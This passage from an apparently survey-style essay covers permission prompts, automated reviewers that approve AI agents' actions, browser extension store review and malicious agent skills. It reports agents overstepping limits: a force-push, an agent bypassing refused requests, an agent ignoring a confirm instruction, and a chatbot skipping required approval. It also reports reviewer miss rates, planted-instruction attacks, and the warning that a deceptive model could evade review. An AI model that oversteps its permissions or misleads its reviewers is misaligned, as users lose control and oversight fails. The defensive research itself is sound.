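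The more important difference between the automated reviewers was who made the final decision. Yan's model flagged every case of overreach but left the decision to users, who approved 46% of them, while Anthropic's reviewer blocked commands itself. Much of the benefit of good detection can therefore be lost if the last step is another approval prompt.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, provide separate evidence on wording. In one of their scenarios, the user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The file name and the recipient both look fine. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied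 what the prompt showed:

| Content of the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

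All four groups saw the same number of prompts and the same share of unsafe requests, so neither can explain the drop from 55% to 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, telling people in the prompt that the attachment came from the raw invoice data, may also have helped, but the difference from showing the full log was small enough to be chance.

Better prompts took twice as long to answer as the short ones. At 33 seconds each, 50 of them would take nearly half an hour, and few people would keep up that effort all day. A designer who wants people to read these prompts has to show far fewer of them.

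### What software practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In their answers, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figure is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their caution, as they may have done in the Android survey. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

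Their attention varied with the request. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data. They also cared whether they could reverse an action, but prompts seldom make this clear. These habits fit the scheme in *How to Ask for Permission*, because people already save their attention for consequences they recognize as severe.

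One practitioner interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to look for an alternative, such as finishing a task without a password file it isn't allowed to read. But a person who refuses to let the flight assistant send a private letter to the travel site does not want it to email the letter to the airline instead. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out the whole approach.

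Repeated approvals may not reflect a user's preference. Yan suggests that software could detect a pattern, such as a user always approving messages to one colleague, and offer a narrow rule to match. This would reduce prompts, but a user who has stopped reading them will produce the same pattern as one who trusts the colleague. If the software offers the rule in another routine prompt, the user may approve that without reading it too.

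### Prompts worth keeping

The agent's plan is the best candidate for a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin, for example, asks the user to approve its plan and later the finished code. For the Lisbon trip, the plan might be to find the dates in the organizer's messages, compare fares on the travel site and buy one ticket for up to 300 euros. A user can judge this plan without technical knowledge and can add that the return flight must be on Sunday.

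Approving a plan protects the user only if ordinary software then enforces it, as Progent and ceLLMate do with their rules. It is also uncertain how well people would spot a harmful step in a plan. Claude Code's 39% rejection rate is encouraging, but only an experiment with planted dangers, like the one with the 1,053 testers, could answer that question.

The assistant should ask the user again before doing anything serious that they couldn't judge from the plan. It should ask before buying the ticket, because only then does the user know the actual flight and fare. It should also ask before sending private information to a destination, or from a source, that the plan did not mention. The message "this form contains two paragraphs from your sister's letter" would give the user a reason to refuse, which a warning naming only the two sites would not.

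Most other requests don't need a prompt. If the organizer's message contains only a link to the conference website, the assistant could open the page without asking, in a separate browser session with no logins or private data. A prompt would help little here, because the user could not easily tell a real conference address from a forged one. A forged page could still supply the wrong dates, but the user would see them on the payment screen before buying the ticket.

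## Automated reviewers in place of the user

If an agent prompts its user only about the plan, the payment and a few other serious steps, something else has to check the rest. An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Unlike a manifest or a sandbox, which applies fixed rules, the reviewer interprets the user's request and judges whether an action fits it.

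Very little in the plugin era resembled an automated reviewer. Internet Explorer's security levels treated all unsigned controls alike, and antivirus programs looked for harmful code, but neither took into account what the user was trying to do. The closest browser example came later, when Google trained software to predict which permission prompts people would refuse.

### Prompts that Chrome learned to quiet

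Websites need a user's permission to send notifications, and most users don't want them. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021), in *"Shhh...be quiet!"*, found that notifications accounted for 74% of Chrome's permission prompts and that desktop users granted only 12% of these requests. Google tested a smaller, quieter prompt in an experiment with more than 40 million users. It cut unnecessary clicks by up to 30%, while the share of requests granted fell by less than 5%.

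At first Chrome showed the quiet prompt on sites whose requests users rarely granted, and to users who had refused three requests in a row. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that replaced the rule about three refusals. It uses how often the user has recently granted or refused such requests, and whether the user clicked or typed just before the site asked. If it predicts that the user is very unlikely to agree, Chrome shows the quiet prompt. In data on more than 20 million prompts, over 99% of its decisions to quiet a prompt were correct. In a Google survey of 13,100 users, 84% rated the quieting at least moderately helpful.

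That figure may overstate the model's accuracy. Google counts a prompt as unwanted if the user doesn't grant the permission, but 51% of those surveyed had not noticed the quiet prompt, so some may have missed a request they would have accepted. This mistake does little harm, because the site gets no access and the user can still allow it later. According to Chromium's notes on its source code, the models only choose between a normal and a quiet prompt and never grant a permission. An agent's reviewer does grant permissions, so its mistakes can let the agent delete files or send private data to a stranger.

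### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives four reasons a coding agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow a planted instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its reviewer mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes, because it had examples from its own staff. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

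Before an action reaches the reviewer, ordinary software checks it against fixed lists. The software allows tools that only read or search, and it allows edits in the project folder because the user can inspect those afterwards. It also applies rules the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter. While auto mode is on, it ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

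Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the reviewer model. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it reasons step by step about the same action before deciding again. Most actions need only the quick answer, which keeps costs down, and the slower check lets through harmless actions that the quick one would have blocked.

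The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user already approved. It also removes tool results, such as web pages and files, because these may contain planted instructions. If a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a website, the reviewer sees the attempt to send them but not the file, and it can recognize that the user never asked for this. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

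In Anthropic's other tests, a reviewer given everything caught fewer overreaching actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced it. A reviewer given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

A reviewer that doesn't receive tool results can't determine where a detail came from. If the flight assistant tried to open the link in the conference organizer's message, the reviewer would receive the user's request and the link's address, but not the message, so it couldn't check who had sent the link.

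When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. The reviewer also checks any task the agent passes to a second agent, which would otherwise treat the task as the user's own request. It checks the second agent's work before the first agent reads the results.

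According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan. The software now denies an action if the company's servers fail to return a decision on it. In March, repeated blocks ended an unattended session, one with nobody there to answer prompts. Now the software only refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue. A few wrong blocks no longer make a long job fail, but an agent under an attacker's influence can also keep trying.

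The reviewer enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". This improves on OpenClaw, where only the agent received Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before acting, and it ignored her. But the reviewer has to find the limit in the conversation each time, and the limit is lost if the software removes that message when it shortens a long conversation, so users who need a guarantee have to write a fixed rule.

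### When the reviewer mistakes a request for consent

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for both checks together:

| Test | Error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

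The slower check prevented nearly all the wrong blocks, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. The 17% is the most relevant figure because it comes from real sessions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might also find harder to catch.

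In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes). The agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server, and the reviewer treated the request as permission. It could make the same mistake after an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic says the reviewer finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether it covers everything the action would affect. Rewording the reviewer's instructions did not produce a fix that was worth the drawbacks.

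The flight assistant could run into this if the user added "and sort out the hotel". To move the user closer to the conference, the assistant might cancel a room that the hotel won't refund. A reviewer would probably recognize that cancelling could cost the user money. It is harder to say whether "sort out" permits that loss, and two people reading the request might disagree.

By November, Anthropic required more explicit consent. To clear a block, the user now has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. This should reduce the typical miss but cause more wrong blocks when users speak loosely. The results Anthropic published in August do not include a new miss rate for real overreach, so the effect is hard to judge.

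### Results since March

Anthropic has also paid two outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research used synthetic attacks, and the reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time when it worked in the coding agent Codex with its automated reviewer.

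The zero is weak evidence about how well Claude Code's reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with the checks off. The models themselves followed almost none of the planted instructions. Codex's protections made a bigger difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03% in Codex's unrestricted mode, but that mode removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so Codex's current rate may be different.

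Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are more realistic than staged attacks, but users chose their own mode. If they preferred manual approval for riskier work, that could explain part of the gap.

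### Reviewers in Chrome and Codex

Chrome's agent has a reviewer called the User Alignment Critic, which Parker explains is a separate model that checks whether each action the planning model proposes serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, it gives the planning model feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

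While the assistant is booking a flight, the critic should reject a planted instruction to cancel the user's hotel, because that has nothing to do with the goal. A planted instruction to pick a worse flight would probably get through, since the user wanted to book a flight. It is less clear whether the critic would stop a hostile review from getting the assistant to copy a private letter into the booking form, because Parker doesn't specify whether the metadata includes the text the assistant types. If it doesn't, the critic can't detect the letter. If it does, an attacker could try to get the planning model to type words that mislead the critic. Parker also gives no error rates.

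Codex runs commands without review if they stay within the limits of its sandbox. When a command needs to exceed those limits, for example to contact a server that the sandbox blocks, the agent requests permission and an automated reviewer answers in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how few actions an automated reviewer leaves for the user. Of 10,000 typical actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 prompts.

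In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. It caught 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. The second rate falls to 90.2% when the test also includes deleting files and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Chrome's User Alignment Critic |
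|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those that fixed lists and rules don't settle | Those that need to leave the sandbox | Every action the planning model proposes |
| Web pages and tool results | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible to the reviewer | No unfiltered web content |
| What happens after repeated refusals | The user decides after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The planning model can return control to the user |
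| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | No published figure |

The two miss rates don't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because real overreach may be harder to recognize than cases written for a test. The reviewers also differ in what they see. Codex's reviewer could read the conference organizer's message and check that the link came from it. But it would also read a forged message, which might convince it just as it had convinced the agent. Hiding the message from the reviewer protects it from forgeries but also removes the evidence it would need to approve the real link with confidence.

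Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI misled the reviewer into approving some commands that the user had not approved. They also warn that the reviewer can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

### Predicting what a user would share

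These reviewers judge whether an action fits the task. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict whether a particular person would agree to share particular data. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. In each of 20 questions, the assistant needed permission to give a tool some data, such as a passport number for a travel booking. Participants could agree or refuse, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

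The researchers then built a model that predicted a person's answers from their earlier ones and from the answers of people who had made similar choices. It correctly predicted 85.1% of the permanent answers from 181 participants who had given enough of them. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person and 77.7% with answers to one to four requests.

The model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, but a program that always predicted yes would have been right 69% of the time, because participants had agreed to share that often. In 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused, the model predicted a yes, and each such mistake would share data against the person's wishes. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only confident predictions were counted, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests, so the user would have to answer the rest.

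The model was poor at predicting decisions about some sensitive data. For payment details, it was right only 59.1% of the time, though most of its errors were refusals. People disagreed most about such data, so other people's answers were less useful for prediction.

Even a model that predicted people's choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes. When participants wrongly thought a tool needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. The approach is therefore better suited to preferences, such as who may see a user's hobbies, than to questions with a factual answer, such as whether an airline needs a passport number for a domestic flight. Wu and colleagues studied only data sharing in imagined situations, so their results may not apply to purchases or deletions.

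### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to both constant prompts and automated reviewers. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 systems that let an individual user's wishes determine what an agent may do. They asked how each system learns what the user wants, how it turns that into rules, and how it enforces them. They found three common aims:

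- Twelve systems reduce the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the request.
- Eleven give their rules a formal basis, such as a precise rule language or labels that track where data may go.
- Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, meaning that the same action under the same rules always gets the same answer. Most do this with ordinary software, and a few leave each decision to the user.

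None of the 21 systems in the survey combines low effort, deterministic enforcement and formal rules. Five combine low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combine low effort with formal rules. ceLLMate is one of the five, but the survey does not count its policies as formal. MiniScope has formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but the survey does not count it as low-effort.

Michael and Roesner classify Progent as a system whose users write the rules themselves, which takes effort. But a model can also draft the rules, which arguably brings Progent close to all three aims, though the draft can be wrong.

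The survey identifies other gaps. No system's enforcement code has been mathematically proven correct, although a proof is realistic because that code is usually a small part of the agent. Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Six systems don't define which attackers they are meant to stop, and only one accounts for the agent's own provider as a possible threat to the user's privacy.

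Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, and Codex. They set up new accounts, granted access to a Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and gave the agents tasks under each available setting. Then they withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

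The products mostly offered either many prompts or a reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex had a clear switch for its reviewer, which was off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session.

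Claude's chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking, even with "Needs approval" selected. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A user who chose "Needs approval" had asked for a prompt, though skipping it may have been sensible for a draft, which does little harm because nobody else receives it. The only way to rule out this automatic approval was to block the tool.

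In Claude Cowork, a new session did not inherit access to a folder, but an old session kept it, and the researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app. Still, the commercial agents generally let users change their permissions later, while most of the research systems did not.

Michael and Roesner studied only five products from two companies, and they could observe the products' behavior but not their code. The products have also changed since then. In late October Anthropic began making auto mode the announced default in most Claude apps, so more users should know that a reviewer is deciding for them. Claude Code users can print the reviewer's default rules and require a prompt for chosen actions even in auto mode. Codex's review policy is open source. These measures make the reviewers less opaque to programmers who read documentation, but probably not to someone using a chatbot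 to sort their mail.

### A tireless reviewer that belongs to the vendor

The best argument for automated review is that an automated reviewer works the same way all day, unlike the people in the experiment with 1,053 testers. It can also examine a long command in seconds, without the annoyance a person feels at being interrupted. For users who had turned off their permission checks, even a reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a large improvement. But Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and in August the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

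An automated reviewer with a consistent miss rate still lets some attacks through. If 1,000 agents followed the same planted instruction to send out data, and the reviewer missed 5.7% of the attempts as it did in March, 57 would succeed. An attacker can also keep rewording the instruction until one version works. A payment authorization limited to 300 euros doesn't have this weakness, because the bank rejects any charge above the limit, however the instruction is worded.

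The reviewer may also share the agent's weaknesses. Claude Code's reviewer is normally another Claude model, and models from one company share much of their training. Anthropic argues that its two layers strengthen each other, since a planted instruction has to get past the filter on tool results and then produce an action that the reviewer accepts. How much they help depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If each misses one attack in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does when their mistakes coincide. Hiding tool results from the reviewer makes shared failures less likely, but it doesn't help when both models misread the user's request in the same way.

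The company that sells the agent usually supplies the reviewer too. It chooses the default rules, decides when to consult the user, and publishes most of the evidence that the reviewer works. It also benefits when agents run longer without stopping, so it has a reason to prefer a reviewer that rarely blocks anything. But the company also sees attacks on many customers and can correct the reviewer for all of them at once, and it will lose some customers if its agent deletes their files. Users can rely somewhat less on the company's judgment, since OpenAI lets them write their own review policy and Anthropic lets them add fixed rules that apply before its reviewer is consulted.

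For the Lisbon trip, it would be safest to keep the price limit, the list of sites and the approval of the final fare outside the reviewer's control. Within those limits, the reviewer could decide smaller questions where a mistake is easy to undo, such as whether the assistant may place a free hold on a seat.

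## Store review, signing and updates

A store's reviewers check a whole program before anyone installs it, whereas an automated reviewer checks an agent's actions one at a time, just before they happen. One store decision covers every user, so store review protects people who would never read a manifest, and it takes much less work than checking each action.

Store reviewers examine one package at one point in time, so they can establish at most that it showed no known bad behavior in their tests. They can't establish how it will behave alongside other programs or what its next version will do.

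### What the browser stores check

Mozilla signs extensions itself after checking them, whereas Authenticode had publishers sign their own code. Since August 2016 the standard version of Firefox has refused to run extensions without Mozilla's signature, including those that developers offer on their own websites. At first, human reviewers tested the extensions in Mozilla's public catalog and read their source code. In 2017 Mozilla switched most of these extensions to automated checks, so a person may look at an extension only after publication, if at all. Mozilla still examines every update to a small group of recommended extensions.

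Google also checks extensions before it publishes them in the Chrome Web Store. Removing an extension from the store only prevents new installations, so both companies keep blocklists. Each browser downloads its blocklist and disables harmful extensions on it, even if the user never learns of the problem.

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly a tenth of all those submitted. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Yet fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection together reached more than 50 million users. A store that catches nearly every malicious extension can still expose many people, because one that survives its first days can keep gaining users.

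*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) covers 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, they had stayed in the store for 380 days after their last update. One, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. Together, the extensions had 280 million users, though anyone with two of them is counted twice.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hsu and colleagues relied on an archive that records the store once a day, so it would have missed many extensions that Google removed within minutes. Their average therefore mostly describes extensions that escaped this quick removal. It is also a rough measure of exposure, since it is too low if earlier versions were harmful too and too high if an extension began fetching harmful code long after its last update.

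User ratings were little help in spotting malicious extensions. About half of these extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5. Google also seems to have missed some easy cases. Nine screenshot extensions had the same core script. Google removed three for policy violations, on dates spread over two months, although none of them had changed in that time.

An extension removed from one store can return to it later or remain available in another. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) reports that 104 extensions returned to Chrome's store after a removal and were labeled as malware by Google at some point. It also identifies 11 malicious extensions that stayed in Microsoft's Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome versions. When the researchers reported seven extensions that were still harmful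 in December 2025, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day. Microsoft could apparently have found them by sharing information with Google, but 72% of removals from Chrome's store have no public reason.

Harmful extensions were still reaching users in 2026. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) describes an extension that was back in Chrome's store in August, apparently newly approved, while it distributed a build that committed advertising-commission fraud. Ofonagoro's *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (2026), published in October, reports on a group of extensions with 13.4 million installations that redirected searches through their operators' servers.

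### An extension that borrowed other extensions' powers

Reviewers normally look at one extension at a time. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) showed how an attacker could exploit this in Firefox, where older extensions shared one set of names for their functions and variables, so any extension could call another's functions.

Suppose one legitimate extension can download files and another can start programs. A malicious extension could use the first to download a harmful program and the second to run it. The malicious extension's own code would contain no sensitive operation for a reviewer to notice. The two legitimate extensions would be confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler.

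The researchers built a tool to find such openings and could exploit nine of the ten most popular Firefox extensions. In a random sample of 323 extensions from the top 2,000, the tool reported 351 openings, and an analyst confirmed 255 of them.

The researchers then tested Mozilla's review. They wrote an extension called ValidateThisWebsite, which checked a page's code for errors when the user clicked a button. Its 50 or so lines included a call to NoScript, a popular security extension, that made NoScript open an address they had chosen. They did nothing to disguise the call and asked for Mozilla's strictest review, which included human inspection of the code. Mozilla accepted the extension two days later without a security warning.

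The address led to an empty site, and the researchers withdrew the extension at once. One submission doesn't show how often reviewers would miss the trick. But a real attacker could have submitted a harmless address and put something malicious there after the review.

Firefox dropped its old extension system in 2017, and the replacement keeps extensions separate from one another. With agents, tools share a space again, because their descriptions and results can all end up in the same prompt. A reviewer who checked only the code of the clock tool in the AgentBound tests would have missed the harmful instructions in its description.

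An extension can also use an agent's powers. *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers’ built-in AI* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that researchers found a way for one extension to take over the AI in Chrome, Edge and three other browsers, read files and spy through the camera.

### A stolen account and a sale

Browsers normally install extension updates without asking the user, so someone who takes over a popular extension inherits its users, its access and its good ratings.

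Cyberhaven, a data security company, lost control of its Chrome extension on 24 December 2024. An employee followed a link in a phishing email to a genuine Google page and authorized an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" (Cyberhaven, 2024). The employee's account had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but no extra login check appeared. The attacker did not need the password, because the employee had given the application permission to publish in the Chrome Web Store.

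The attacker copied Cyberhaven's extension, added code that stole Facebook account data and login cookies, and uploaded the result as a new version, which passed Google's usual review. The malicious code was active for about 25 hours, and browsers that updated automatically during that time received it (Ting, 2024, *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*). Cyberhaven removed the package within an hour of noticing, but the code remained active for about two hours after that. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the same campaign may have compromised more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users.

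Cyberhaven complained that the store did not let it sign its own extension. The complaint was reasonable, because the attacker had not obtained the company's signing keys. If the store had required the developer's signature as well as its own approval, it could have rejected the attacker's update. Google now lets developers opt in to this requirement.

The same weakness affected Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency. In December 2025, attackers used a leaked key to upload a version of its extension directly to Chrome's store, bypassing the company's internal review. The Hacker News (2025) reports that about $8.5 million was stolen as a result.

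The developer of QuickLens, an extension for searching with Google Lens, apparently sold it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the developer listed it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. A new owner appeared on its store page on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February. QuickLens kept working as before for its 7,000 users, but it also removed security protections from web pages and contacted a server every five minutes for code to run. ShotBird, another extension from the same developer, had a "Featured" badge from Google before it went to a new owner and also became malicious.

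An owner can also publish a harmless extension and add malicious code years later. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five extensions that behaved normally from 2018 until mid-2024, when an update made them download code every hour. The operators used that code to record the browsing of 300,000 people. Most of the other users counted in the title were affected by a parallel spyware campaign. A perfect review of the 2018 versions would have found nothing wrong.

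### Manifest V3 and code that arrives later

The packages for QuickLens and the five ShadyPanda extensions contained code to fetch and run other code, but not the harmful code itself. A reviewer could read every line and still not know what the extension would do the next day. Manifest V3, which Google released in late 2020, bans remotely hosted code for this reason. An extension's package must include all its code, so developers have to submit a new version to change it.

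Extensions may still download data, and it can be hard to prevent that data from being run as code. QuickLens saved the downloaded code as ordinary text. It then added an invisible image to each page and set the text as the code to run when the image loaded. John Tuckner of Annex Security explained that someone inspecting the extension's files would see only a function for creating images.

The Cyberhaven attacker included the code for stealing data in the extension's package, so the attacker's server supplied only settings, including which website to target. Manifest V3 gives reviewers the chance to find such code, but Google's review missed it.

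### Ad blockers and the store owner's power

Manifest V3 also changed how extensions block network requests, which led to a long dispute. Ad blockers used to examine each request a page made and decide whether to stop it. Under the new system, most extensions give Chrome a list of rules, and Chrome does the blocking. Google argued that this is faster, and also more private because an extension can block advertisements without seeing every address the browser contacts.

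Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected that fixed rules couldn't do everything his program did. Google's first proposal also limited each extension to 30,000 rules, and one popular filter list contained more than that. Google later raised the limits and postponed the change several times. In 2025 Chrome stopped running extensions that used the old format, including the full version of uBlock Origin. Hill offers a simpler version that works with the new format.

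Google's privacy argument makes sense for an ad blocker that needs only rules. It is less convincing as a defense against malicious extensions, because they can still get permission to observe requests, and those with access to a site can read its pages anyway. The ban on remote code didn't require the change to ad blocking, since Firefox adopted the ban and kept the old way of blocking requests.

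Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so critics suspected that it wanted weaker ad blockers. Whatever its motives, Google had a financial interest in its own decisions about what was safe, and people who disagreed had to switch browsers. Central control can also fail by accident. In May 2019 Mozilla let a signing certificate expire, and Firefox disabled nearly all of its users' extensions.

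An AI agent company that runs a directory of tools could face a similar conflict of interest. If it sold its own travel service, it would have a reason to find fault with a rival's booking tool. Publishing the rules and the reason for each rejection would help outsiders tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace

OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, distributes skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. The marketplace began with very little central control. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher needed only a SKILL.md text file and an account more than a week old.

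The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026 and found that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it called ClawHavoc. Other counts differ widely. They include those in Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, which examines the same campaign; *Technical Report* (2026), which describes a scan of a historical copy of ClawHub; and *SKILLLITE* (2026), which cites a study of several public registries.

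| Count | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | Everything on ClawHub at the time |
| Koi, by 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Continued scans as ClawHub grew |
| Antiy, by 5 February | Not stated | At least 1,184 | Skills linked to 12 publisher accounts |
| *Technical Report* | Historical copy of ClawHub | 76 | Manual confirmation of only some suspicious skills |
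| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | Malicious behavior confirmed |

These counts measure different things. Attackers uploaded many near-copies, and one account published 677 of the skills in Antiy's count. About one in eight skills was malicious in Koi's first audit, compared with fewer than one in 600 in the study of several registries. Neither figure measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, especially since attackers inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills more prominent.

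Most of the attacks were simple. A skill offered something useful, such as video summaries, and had professional-looking documentation. Under "Prerequisites", it told the user to install another program first, which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners could not open. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a false prerequisite of this kind in 607 of the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub.

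The most common attack through agent skills keeps the harmful code out of the package that a reviewer would see, which is close to what Manifest V3 forbids. A marketplace could block this attack by requiring publishers to include any extra software in the package or take it from a source the marketplace has checked. That requirement would also burden honest developers whose skills depend on outside programs.

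Koi, which sells security tools and so has an interest in the claim, argues that manual review can't keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills. Google, however, reviews a store that gained about 2,700 extensions a month in the period Hsu and colleagues studied. But skills can be harder to check than extensions, because a malicious skill doesn't need to contain a malicious program that a scanner could find. Some of those in *MalSkillBench* used plain text to redefine the agent's identity and goals. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) therefore argues that a review has to consider a skill's purpose, the access it uses and where it sends data, as well as its code.

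Mistakes in review can do serious damage because a skill can use everything the agent can. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, warns that unless skills are isolated from the agent, installing a malicious one gives it complete control of the agent's identity. Browser plugins had much the same problem.

### Tools that run on someone else's computer

Some MCP servers are packages that run on the user's computer, and a store can inspect these much as it inspects extensions. Others run on their makers' computers, as do many of the connectors that link assistants to online services. A directory can test these remote servers, but their owners can change the code at any time without submitting the change for review.

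The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, checks that a publisher controls the name it uses. It leaves security scanning to others. A listing therefore links a program to a publisher, roughly as an Authenticode certificate did.

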